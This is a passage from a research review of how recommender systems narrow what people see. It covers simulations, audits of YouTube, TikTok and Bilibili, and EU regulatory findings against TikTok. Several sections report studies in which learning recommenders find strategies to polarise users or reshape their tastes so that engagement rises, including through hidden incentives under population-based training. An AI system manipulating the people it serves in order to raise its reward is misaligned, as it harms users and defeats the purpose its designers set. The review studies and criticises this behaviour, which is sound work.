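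When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users became slightly too alike and then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made similar users more alike than their tastes warranted, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in value for them. This happens because users often choose an item partly for its place near the top of the list, but the recommender treats the choice as pure evidence of taste and ranks similar items higher in the next round. Randomly paired users also became too alike, most under the popularity ranking and least under the ranking by tags.

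Chaney and colleagues conclude that platforms which retrain in this way encourage users to consume a narrower range of items. That holds for the population, but counting items in their simulation can't show it for an individual, because every user ends up with exactly 100 different items under any recommender. A user's 100 items might be more similar to one another than they would otherwise have been, but the study doesn't measure this. Chaney and colleagues also found that users who got less value tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbours, and they attribute the loss to the overlap. Both may instead happen because a recommender that misjudges someone with unusual tastes gives her items that she values less and that other users also consume.

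Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation in their own software and ran each recommender 400 times. Their results didn't match the original exactly, but repeated training again made users much more alike than a single training did. The original description didn't specify some details that affected the results, such as whether a new item could appear in a user's list again later. Lucherini and colleagues therefore tried many possible versions and chose the one whose results came closest to the original, which makes the replication weaker support than it sounds.

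They then replaced the random new items with items from simulated creators, who shifted their output towards whatever had drawn users in the last round. Each creator began with a fairly even mix and ended up making only a few kinds of item. This happened under every recommender, even the ideal one, but it went further when recommendations were based on popularity or friends' choices. The study measured variety within each creator's work, so it doesn't show whether the whole catalogue became less varied, since creators could each specialise in something different.

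### A record that stops resembling the person

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started their simulation with about a million real ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films on MovieLens. They compared a method that recommends what similar users liked, a form of matrix factorisation that learns to rank items, and a list of the most popular films the user hasn't seen. In each of 20 rounds, the recommender produced a list for every user. The simulated user picked a film from the list, with films nearer the top more likely to be chosen, and the software generated a rating from the user's average rating, the film's average rating and random noise. It then added the result to the user's record and retrained the recommender.

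Variety fell across the population. With each round, the recommended films became more popular, and a smaller share of the catalogue appeared in at least one user's list. This share fell most for the ranking form of matrix factorisation, which had started with fairly wide coverage.

Mansoury and colleagues measured how far the mix of genres in each person's record had moved from where it began, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence rose with all three methods, but it can rise whether the mix narrows or broadens. It is 0.22 if someone's record goes from an even split between comedies and dramas to 80% comedies, and 0.19 for the reverse change. Mansoury and colleagues acknowledge that either could produce their result. They point to over-concentration as the explanation because the records of men and women grew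 more alike. Women had supplied only a quarter of the ratings, and their records moved further from the original mix than men's did.

Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's picture of its users changes while the users' own tastes do not. The simulated users choose from a list by position alone, so a horror fan who gets a list of comedies is as likely as anyone else to take the top one. The simulation is an extreme case, but it shows how misleading a log can be, since an analyst who read the final records as preferences would conclude that thousands of people had changed their minds about films.

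### Narrowing without a recommender

Some earlier studies found that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's less varied, a combination known as the diversity paradox. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* that the apparent gain for individuals disappears when researchers follow them over time.

The simulation used purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It started from the first six months of records, then generated two years of choices, with each user as active on each day as she had been in the real data. The eight recommenders were retrained every month. Each time a user chose an item, she took it from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise she chose unaided from candidates that were 40%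 generally popular items, 40% items from her own history and 20% items new to her.

Barlacchi and colleagues measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For one person, it is 0 if she has consumed each of her items equally often and approaches 1 if a few of them dominate. For the population, it measures how unequally total consumption is spread across items. The results after two years depended heavily on the data.

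| Effect of relying more on recommendations | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness of each person's consumption | Little change, or a modest rise | Clear rise with every recommender |
| Evenness across the population | Fall with most recommenders | Little change |
| Overlap between users | More than doubled with three recommenders | Rose by 15% at most |

SpectralCF, a recommender, reduced evenness across the Amazon population the most. The population's collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody used the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. On Last.fm, the same recommender led individuals to spread their listening more evenly over the artists they already played, but did not lead them to new ones.

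Barlacchi and colleagues followed users month by month and found that each person's consumption became less even at every adoption rate. They conclude that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume. But consumption also narrowed at an adoption rate of zero, where no user ever takes a recommendation. That narrowing must come from the rule for unaided choice, which keeps returning users to popular items and to their own past choices. Isolating a recommender's effect requires comparing people who use it with people who don't at the same date. On Last.fm, that comparison favours the recommender, even after two years.

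The Gini coefficient is also an awkward measure of one person's variety, because it leaves out everything that person never consumed. Someone who plays a single song a hundred times scores 0, the same as someone who plays a hundred songs once each. Suppose a customer buys five different things once each, scoring 0, then buys five new things once each and one old favourite five more times. Her score rises to 0.3, which counts as a loss of variety, although she has bought twice as many different things. Part of the measured decline in variety over two years may only reflect people returning to their favourites.

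The simulations are therefore better evidence that retraining can make people more alike than that it narrows what each person consumes. What a user sees never affects her underlying taste in these simulations, so they can't show what a recommender would do if it could learn to change that taste.

### Why planning ahead rewards changing the user

Retraining introduces errors in these simulations because the recommenders don't account for their own influence on the data. One remedy is to model that influence. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to correct for it, which increased the value to users and reduced the excess overlap. But a system that maximises future engagement can also use a model of how recommendations affect people to choose the recommendations whose effects increase engagement most.

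Suppose a user with broad tastes clicks on 50% of the clips in a varied feed. She clicks on only 40% of football clips, but each one she sees has a 10% chance of turning her into a football fan, and a fan clicks on 90% of football clips. A short-sighted recommender compares 50% with 40% and keeps her feed varied.

A long-horizon recommender adds up the clicks it expects from all future recommendations, counting each step as a fraction *g* of the one before. If *g* is 0.9, a varied feed is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and a user who is already a fan is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Let *V* be the value of showing the user nothing but football from now on. The first clip brings 0.4 clicks on average, after which she is either a fan or back where she started:

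*V* = 0.4 + 0.9(0.1 × 9 + 0.9*V*)

This gives *V* = 6.4, so the recommender does better by showing her football. It gives up some clicks now in return for a user who is easier to satisfy later. With these figures, showing football is better whenever *g* is above 0.71, a horizon of only about 3.5 recommendations. Nobody has to program the system to change her tastes. The same calculation would apply to a music service that gradually introduced someone to jazz, and it doesn't take into account whether the user welcomes the change.

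Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram to trace this incentive. In a typical reinforcement-learning recommender, the "state", meaning the information the system uses to make its next choice, is a summary of recent clicks. They illustrate what this summary leaves out with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical data on the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

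Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's hidden interests to the diagram. Arrows run from each recommendation to her later interests, from those interests to her later clicks, and from the clicks to the system's reward. A system can increase its reward through this chain without representing her interests, if it learns from experience that some sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the state would easily remove the link between hidden interests and clicks, and that safeguards against related problems, in which a system interferes with its own reward signal, don't carry over to this one.

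Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated readers of political content, designed to reproduce a known cause of opinion change among social media users. The simulation was much smaller than any real service. Its recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action brings in the long run. The recommender consistently learned to polarise the readers with its early recommendations and then show them content that matched their new views. This shows that an ordinary learning method can find the strategy when recommendations can shift users' views. How far the strategy is possible on a real platform depends on how easily people's views change.

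### Short-sighted systems that act like planners

If planning ahead creates the incentive, designers might try to remove it by rewarding the system only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this can fail. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, and the training method may reward the second even if designers intended only the first.

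They built a simple game to detect this. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in that round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current round's reward should therefore always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth and makes small random changes to the settings that control how they all learn. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but copies that had cooperated earlier now scored well, so the training kept and copied them. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating.

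Q-learning sometimes failed the same test without any such selection, even with the weight on future rewards set to zero. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated after a previous cooperation, when rewards were high, and it attributed the high reward to its current move when the previous move had caused it.

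Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Seeing an article at the top of the page increased a user's interest in its topic, so some drift was inevitable. Users also came to use the service more or less often depending on how much the topic interested them. The recommender trained with selection learned to predict clicks more quickly than the ordinary one, and its users' interests changed faster and further. When the two recommenders were equally accurate, interests drifted more under the one trained with selection only if accuracy was above 60%. Below that, they drifted less, apparently because weaker learners couldn't exploit their influence.

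After a few hundred rounds, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The recommender could reach that point partly by driving everyone else away, which improves its predictions without changing anyone's preferences. An analyst who looked only at the combined log would see users become more uniform and might mistake this for a change in taste.

As a safeguard, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The problem may also arise outside population-based training, since many platforms A/B test versions of a recommender and keep the one with the most engagement. If a test runs long enough for users' tastes to shift, it could favour a version that makes its users easier to please, even if every version predicts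 only the next click.

### Forecasting how a feed will change its users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that before platforms release a new recommender, they predict how it would change users' tastes. This requires a user model in which recommendations can change tastes.

In their model, each user has a hidden internal state. It consists of her current preferences, represented by a vector like the one in matrix factorisation, and anything else that affects her later behaviour, such as her beliefs about what the service will offer. At each step, she sees a slate (a list of items) and chooses one item. Her next state depends on her previous state and the slate. A platform can record the slates and her choices, but not her state.

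The method learns how preferences change from that record, in these steps:

1. A transformer reads a user's past slates and choices and produces a probability distribution over her preferences at the next step.
2. A fixed choice rule turns those preferences and the next slate into a probability for each item. In the experiments, the rule makes an item's probability proportional to how common it is on the slate, multiplied by *e* raised to a multiple of its value to her.
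3. Training adjusts the transformer until the choices it predicts match the ones people made.
4. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the software lets it produce a slate, draws a simulated choice, adds both to the user's history and repeats the process. Many such runs give a range of likely future tastes.

The transformer's estimates of a user's preferences depend heavily on the choice rule. The transformer never receives her true preferences, so it can only infer the ones that would explain her choices if she followed the rule. Carroll and colleagues had to assume the rule rather than learn it from data.

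They tested the method on simulated users because they could compare inferred preferences with true ones only in simulation. The simulated users followed an economic theory of "chosen preferences", in which people move towards tastes that will be convenient. Someone who expects the service to offer mostly football has a reason to start liking football, which she weighs against her attachment to her current tastes. They trained the transformer on 7,500 ten-step histories. On 2,500 others, it inferred preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of change, even when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong. A wrong rule also produced worse predictions of people's choices, which a platform could detect in its own logs.

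### Comparing the change with "natural" drift

People's tastes change anyway, so a forecast of change doesn't show that anything is wrong. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the forecast with how a person's tastes would develop if she could see all the content there is and choose freely from it. As a practical substitute, they use the tastes she would develop under a recommender that shows random items, and call the result "natural" preference shifts. They also compare the forecast with her initial tastes.

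Both comparisons measure how much the items a user chose under the recommender would be worth to her if she had different tastes. Suppose a recommender has turned her into a football fan and now shows her football, which she values highly. The metric flags the change for investigation if the feed would be worth little to her with her original tastes, or with the tastes she would have developed from random recommendations. To penalise such changes, Carroll and colleagues train a recommender to maximise the sum of the values under all three sets of tastes, not just the value under her current tastes.

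In the main experiment, every user's tastes started close to the same point on a circle. Carroll and colleagues made users choose less randomly in two other parts of the circle, so that a recommender would gain by moving them there. If half the items on a slate are worth 1 to a user and half are worth 0, she picks one of the better items 73% of the time in the part where this effect is weaker, and 98% of the time in the part where it is stronger.

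They trained a short-sighted and a long-horizon recommender, each with and without the penalty. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Value to current tastes | Value to initial tastes | Value to tastes under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
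| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by gathering its users in one region of the circle, far from where they had started. The items it showed them would have been worth nothing on average to their earlier selves. On the combined score, it did 35% worse than the short-sighted recommender, which did 40% worse than the long-horizon recommender with the penalty. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly, so dropping the long horizon only reduced the problem.

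The penalised recommender had a built-in advantage in these percentages because it was trained on the same sum that Carroll and colleagues used to rank it. The ranking also depends on giving the three values equal weight. If value to current tastes counted three times as much as each of the others, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender would narrowly beat the short-sighted one. At six times as much, it would also beat the penalised one. Carroll and colleagues say the penalty lowers engagement slightly, but the fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is 30%, which few companies would consider slight.

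A platform couldn't compute these scores exactly, because it doesn't know how its users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the test using their learned model instead of the true rules, both to train the recommenders and to score them. The penalised recommender still had a higher true score than the unpenalised one, 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model's estimate of the unpenalised score was 7.17, more than twice the true value. That error is larger than the gap between the long-horizon and short-sighted recommenders in the table. The estimates could be used to tell a very manipulative recommender from a careful one, but they might not be accurate enough to distinguish two with closer scores.

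### What the penalty leaves unprotected

The random recommender is not a neutral standard, because a random feed reflects whatever the catalogue contains. On a service where most videos are prank clips, a growing taste for prank clips would count as natural. In the experiment, the random recommender left users' tastes fairly spread out but moved them in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. Carroll and colleagues say their list of safe changes is incomplete and accept that the penalty will also discourage some harmless changes.

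The penalty also does not protect variety. The earlier user's taste for topic A rose from 0.55 to 0.84 over ten rounds of pure A, but would have slipped to 0.52 with random topics. The next item about A is worth 0.84 to her current self, 0.55 to her original self and 0.52 to the self she would have become with random topics, a total of 1.91. If her feed had instead matched her original taste, with 55% A and 45% B, the total would be about 1.51. The penalised recommender would still choose pure A, because all three versions of her like A at least slightly better than B and the score adds up the value of single items. The penalty would stop a recommender from turning a documentary lover into a football fan, but not from showing someone only the topic they slightly prefer.

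Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from changing its users' tastes, and they acknowledge that this may not be true in every real setting. Real tastes also depend on beliefs about the world, not just on expectations about the feed, so learning how they change might take far more data, and more varied data. In 2022, they noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

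Real logs contain the slates and choices that the method needs, and a platform could check whether it predicts people's later choices. Good predictions would give some confidence in the model but wouldn't confirm the preferences it infers. Carroll and colleagues define a preference by the behaviour it produces at that moment, and recognise that this leaves out what people want in the longer term. If the prank clips that Ana regrets filled her record from the beginning, the model would infer that she had always liked them. A feed of these clips would then score well by both her current and initial tastes, and the penalty would give a recommender no reason to show her anything else.

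## Observation of live feeds through test accounts, viewing records and official investigations

Simulated users behave as their programmers decide, so no simulation can show how much a real feed narrows. Researchers can find out more by running automated accounts on a live service or by collecting real people's viewing records. Regulators can also demand a company's internal documents. A feed is a trap only if it is narrow, the user would want a wider one on reflection, and leaving is difficult. Most of this evidence bears on only one or two of those conditions.

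### Accounts that have no tastes

A test account, often called a sock puppet, is a real account that a script operates. Researchers know exactly what each account played and for how long, so they can make two accounts behave differently and attribute any difference between their feeds, beyond chance variation, to that behaviour.

Test accounts can show exposure narrowing and how a feed responds to attempts to leave it, but they can't show taste narrowing or what anyone would want on reflection, because a script has no tastes. A script could reproduce Ana's evening viewing to the second, and the platform would presumably respond as it does to Ana, but the test wouldn't capture her regret about the prank clips the next morning.

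Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, tested how strongly YouTube's short-video feed responds to viewing time. They collected 1,000 starting videos on each of four political topics, and from each video a script scrolled through 50 recommendations under two conditions. In one, it left every video after 3 seconds. In the other, it stayed for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant to the topic the language model GPT-4o rated the video's title, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant). The researchers also used these scores to measure the results. The averages below are their published totals divided by 50.

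| Topic | Average relevance, 3 seconds on every video | Average relevance, longer on relevant videos |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| China in general | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| South China Sea dispute | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The feed clearly responded to viewing time, at least on the broad topics. Dagtas and colleagues also describe "a rapid narrowing of content diversity", but they didn't measure diversity. An average of 0.32 means that between 16% and 32% of the videos were related to Russia, up from between 8% and 16%. The rest could have been about anything. If the account that skipped everything was shown mostly football, its feed was less varied than that of the account that lingered on videos about Russia.

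They also call the differences in viewing time small. But on a service where videos last less than a minute, 60 seconds is the whole video and 3 seconds is a skip, so it makes sense for a recommender to treat them differently. The study shows that a feed can adapt within 50 videos, which makes rapid narrowing possible, but it doesn't establish any of the three conditions for a trap.

### Narrowing on a new account

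In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of videos recommended to test accounts. They recorded two people watching a total of 1,719 videos on short-video apps and had a program interview each of them about their viewing. They then trained an AI agent for each person to predict, from a video's images and sound, how long that person would watch and whether they would like it. The agents operated new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and the researchers counted how many content categories appeared in each run of 50 recommendations.

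After 800 videos, the number of categories had fallen by 20% for the first agent and 40% for the second. At the two people's average viewing times, 800 videos take about 1.7 and 4.9 hours, so this much narrowing could happen within a few days of ordinary use.

This is direct evidence that exposure narrowed, but only relative to the account's own first recommendations. A platform has no data on a new user and has to begin with a wide sample, so almost any personalisation will reduce the number of categories. A second new account that watched at random would have been a more informative comparison, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one. The percentages also don't show how narrow the feed became. A fall from 30 categories to 24 in every 50 videos would be a 20% reduction, and many people would still call the result varied.

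The agents imitated the two people only roughly. The first person's median viewing time was 5 seconds, and the agent's predictions were off by 5.1 seconds on average. The second agent was off by 19.1 seconds, the same as a general-purpose language model without the training, although its relative error was lower. Removing the profile based on the interview increased the first agent's relative error by only 2.6%. The results therefore show how Bilibili responded to the agents' viewing patterns, and it might have responded differently to the two people.

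### Separating the recommender from the user

A feed can be narrow because its user keeps choosing the same things. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's contribution from the user's in political viewing. They started with the desktop browsing records of nearly 88,000 people in a representative American panel, from October 2021 to December 2022. From these they chose 125 viewing histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with substantial far-right viewing. The experiment followed the same steps for each history:

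1. Four logged-in accounts watched the first 60 videos in the history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.
2. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
3. The other three let YouTube decide. One always took the first video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

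Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video's partisanship by its channel. They subtracted the score of the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations from the score of the account that followed the real person, and interpreted the difference as the person's own preference.

On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrists, large for the heaviest far-right viewers, and steady throughout the experiment. It was also larger after a burst of far-right viewing. Earlier research had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing later, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that this happens because the person's preferences have changed, not because YouTube overreacts to the burst.

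These results count against one mechanism from the two-topic models, in which the recommender shows people only their favourite side. That would have led to more partisan viewing than people chose on their own, but YouTube's recommender led to less.

But a moderate feed can still be narrow, since sixty videos from one centrist news channel would get about the same average score as a mixture from across the political spectrum. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compared the popularity of the videos and found no consistent effect of the recommender, unlike the simulations in which recommendations became steadily more popular. They didn't measure the variety of topics, so their study doesn't show whether the first condition for a trap was met.

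It is also unclear how much of the measured preference is the person's own. The histories come from people who were already using YouTube, and some of the later videos they watched were probably recommendations they had accepted. Suppose a recommender had strengthened someone's taste for topic A before the experiment began and had since become more balanced. The experiment would find a user with a strong taste for A and a recommender that moderated it. The experiment can show what the recommender adds to a person's present habits, but not whether it helped form them.

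The findings apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company made algorithm changes that it claimed reduced viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this mattered much but can't rule it out. They used logged-in accounts because their tests showed that YouTube recommends differently to logged-out viewers, which is a reason for caution about the logged-out sessions in the Shorts study.

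### How easily an account escapes

Test accounts are best suited to measuring how hard it is to leave a type of recommended content, because a script can change its behaviour completely at a chosen moment. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used this to measure how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Their bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history.

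Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar 30 to 40 videos after the switch, however long the earlier history was. The homepage took longer to adapt, especially for accounts with the longer history. Its average partisanship became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90. The sidebar may adapt faster because it depends more on the video now playing.

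At the average viewing time in this experiment, 30 videos take just under two hours, a modest effort for someone determined to change her feed. However, the bots had a list of centrist videos from another person's history, so they didn't need to find any in their own recommendations. They also never had to resist a far-right video. The experiment therefore measures how soon recommendations change once a user has already changed what she watches.

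Zhao and colleagues tested a harder way out, in which the account can only react to what the feed offers. Each agent first watched 400 videos in its usual manner. For the next 400 it reversed its behaviour, so that a video it would normally have watched for longer than 90% of others got one of its shortest viewing times. They compared the mix of categories before the reversal, *P*, with the mix after it, *P*′, using a measure called Bubble Escape Potential (BEP):

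BEP = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*P*′ ‖ *M*)

Here *M* is the average of the two mixes, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Mansoury and colleagues used to compare genre mixes. The score is 0 if the reversal changes nothing and 1 if the two mixes share no category.

| Platform | BEP, first agent | BEP, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

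Zhao and colleagues interpret a higher score as meaning that escape is easier. Douyin kept recommending nearly the same mix of videos even after the second agent reversed what the account watched and skipped.

But the BEP measures how much a feed changes, not whether it becomes more varied. Suppose a feed shows only comedy. If it changes to equal parts comedy, music, sport and news, the BEP is 0.55. If it changes to only music, the BEP is 1, even though the feed is no more varied than before.

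For the first agent on Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of the feed to 6.25% after the reversal, and several kinds of music video took its place. The ten most common categories made up 50.5% of the feed before the reversal and 51% after it, so the feed changed a good deal but stayed about as concentrated. It also wasn't very narrow to begin with, if its largest category made up little more than a sixth of it.

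Chance also contributes to the score. If a platform had 100 equally common categories and ignored the reversal, two samples of 400 videos would still differ enough to give a BEP of about 0.09. A platform with more categories would tend to score higher even if it responded no better to the reversal. Zhao and colleagues could have estimated the effect of chance by running the agents for another 400 videos without the reversal, but they report no such test. The differences between platforms are therefore hard to interpret. If chance raised Douyin's score for the second agent, its response was even weaker than the score suggests.

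The two escape experiments used different platforms and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable, but both show that leaving a feed takes more than one or two changes of behaviour. How much more may depend on whether the user can bring in something new, through a search or a friend's link, or can only skip what she is offered. Ana finds skipping difficult, and a feed that would adapt after she skipped thirty prank clips is little use to her if she can't skip the first three.

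### Viewing records and the user's own choices

Records of real people's viewing avoid the artificial behaviour of scripted test accounts, but they also reflect the users' own choices, which are hard to separate from the effect of the recommender.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of shoppers who visit Amazon for winter gloves, notice a recommended hat and click on it. Earlier researchers had counted such clicks and concluded that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. But someone who needs gloves may well need a hat too, and might have searched for one without the recommendation. The click shows that the recommendation was a convenient way to reach the hat's page, but it doesn't show that the recommendation caused the visit.

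The same problem affects comparisons of variety. Suppose that people who accept most of their recommendations watch five kinds of video a month, while people who search for themselves watch ten. The recommender may have narrowed the first group's viewing, or people with few interests may be content with their recommendations while people with many interests have to search. The records would look the same in both cases.

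Following each person over time controls for differences between people that were there from the start, but it doesn't separate changes the feed caused from those that would have happened anyway, such as a new parent's sudden interest in videos about babies.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that, in earlier studies of YouTube viewing records, consumption of "radical" political videos didn't increase on average over several months or within a session. It also correlated strongly with what the same people consumed elsewhere on the web, which suggests that users' own interests matter a great deal. But the records contained only the videos that people clicked on, so YouTube could have been recommending more extreme videos that they ignored.

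Data from TikTok come closer to showing what people were offered, because the app plays recommended videos without waiting for a click. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed records that 347 users had requested under European privacy law and donated to researchers. The records covered 9.2 million views of 4.9 million videos, an average of about 26,500 per person.

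Vombatkere and colleagues classified each video as either exploitation, meaning that TikTok was serving an interest it had already inferred, or exploration. A single link to an earlier video is enough for a video to count as exploitation. Under one rule, the link is a hashtag shared with a recent video that the user liked. Other rules use the accounts the user follows. Exploitation made up between 30% and 50% of the users' first thousand videos.

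By this measure, at least half of what TikTok showed new users wasn't based on their known interests, which doesn't suggest a feed that narrows within a few hours. But the measure doesn't track how varied the videos are. A feed made up entirely of exploitation could still cover cooking, chess, football, jazz and cats if the user had liked videos about all five, while a user who never likes anything and follows nobody could get a hundred cat videos in a row, none of which would count as exploitation under either rule.

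The users' own choices also complicate the finding that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation. A football fan likes football videos and also watches them for longer. If TikTok shows her more football because of her viewing time, the videos will still share hashtags with the ones she liked, so her likes could appear to be the cause.

Experiments with test accounts have produced conflicting results about which user actions most affect recommendations. Vombatkere and colleagues cite an experiment by Boeker and Urman in which following an account had the strongest effect and liking came second. They also cite one by the *Wall Street Journal* in which viewing time alone was a strong signal. In the newspaper's investigation, accounts that lingered on videos about depression were often shown many more.

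*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments of this kind and found that their results were hard to reproduce and didn't stay valid for long. One possible reason is that test accounts often use TikTok's website, where the recommender may ignore likes and follows. The five bots that Vombatkere and colleagues used for comparison also ran on the website.

The length of an experiment can also affect its findings. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, accounts that watched selected videos got steadily more of what they had shown an interest in. Accounts that liked videos at random got a wider range of topics at first, and their feeds turned strongly towards known interests only after about 1,000 videos, so a test that stopped after 500 would have missed the change.

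When an account followed creators, the videos in its feed became less similar to one another. The study interprets this as a sign of personalisation. If so, a feed can become more personal and more varied at the same time, and strong personalisation is not evidence that a platform has met even the first condition for a trap.

Viewing records could help with the second condition, because each comes from a real person who could say whether she wanted a wider feed. The donated TikTok records show what people watched, liked, searched for and followed, but not what they thought of it afterwards.

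### The European Commission's case against TikTok

Regulators can obtain evidence that outside researchers can't. The European Commission has been investigating TikTok since 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) traces the Commission's latest charges to two duties in that law. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission can therefore establish a breach without proving that any particular user is trapped.

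In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender, which it said encourage an "autopilot mode" and can weaken self-control. It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it, and said the app's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss.

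The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them by every available means.

These charges are about overuse. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the European Commission accused TikTok of making its feed too moreish. In the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok.

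The findings of 6 November 2026 are much closer to the idea of a trap. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. It believes TikTok did not assess the risk properly or do enough to reduce it.

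Officials told journalists that investigators had obtained internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). The investigators concentrated on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because they were concerned about repetition. One official described chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos.

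If that description is typical of these users, their feeds are narrow by any reasonable comparison. But the Commission hasn't published how many users get such chains, how it decided that two videos were similar or what it compared the feeds with. Officials say they must keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can examine and dispute the evidence, but outside researchers can't yet check it.

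The Commission's standard for harm also differs from the second condition for a trap, because it is based on damage to mental health, such as increased anxiety or worse eating disorders, rather than on what the user would prefer. Someone can want a feed about dieting, even on reflection, and still be harmed by it, while someone else can be bored by a feed of cooking videos without being harmed. The Commission may have good reasons to protect the first person even though she wants the feed.

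The charges are more specific about difficulty in leaving than any of the academic audits. According to Martin's account of the findings, refreshing the feed helps only briefly and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* adds a reason: the Commission believes the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. A user who presses the button but keeps watching such videos would then get more of them.

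If the Commission is right, TikTok is applying revealed preference even where the user has said her behaviour is misleading. Pressing the button is also some evidence of what she wants on reflection, so the finding would bear on the second condition too, at least for people who have pressed it.

A TikTok spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's claims are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that the company gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, as quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says that users "cannot easily escape". A controlled test with published methods could help settle this disagreement about the third condition.

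The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Officials told journalists that the case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommender. They also said it had inspired part of the proposed KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children.

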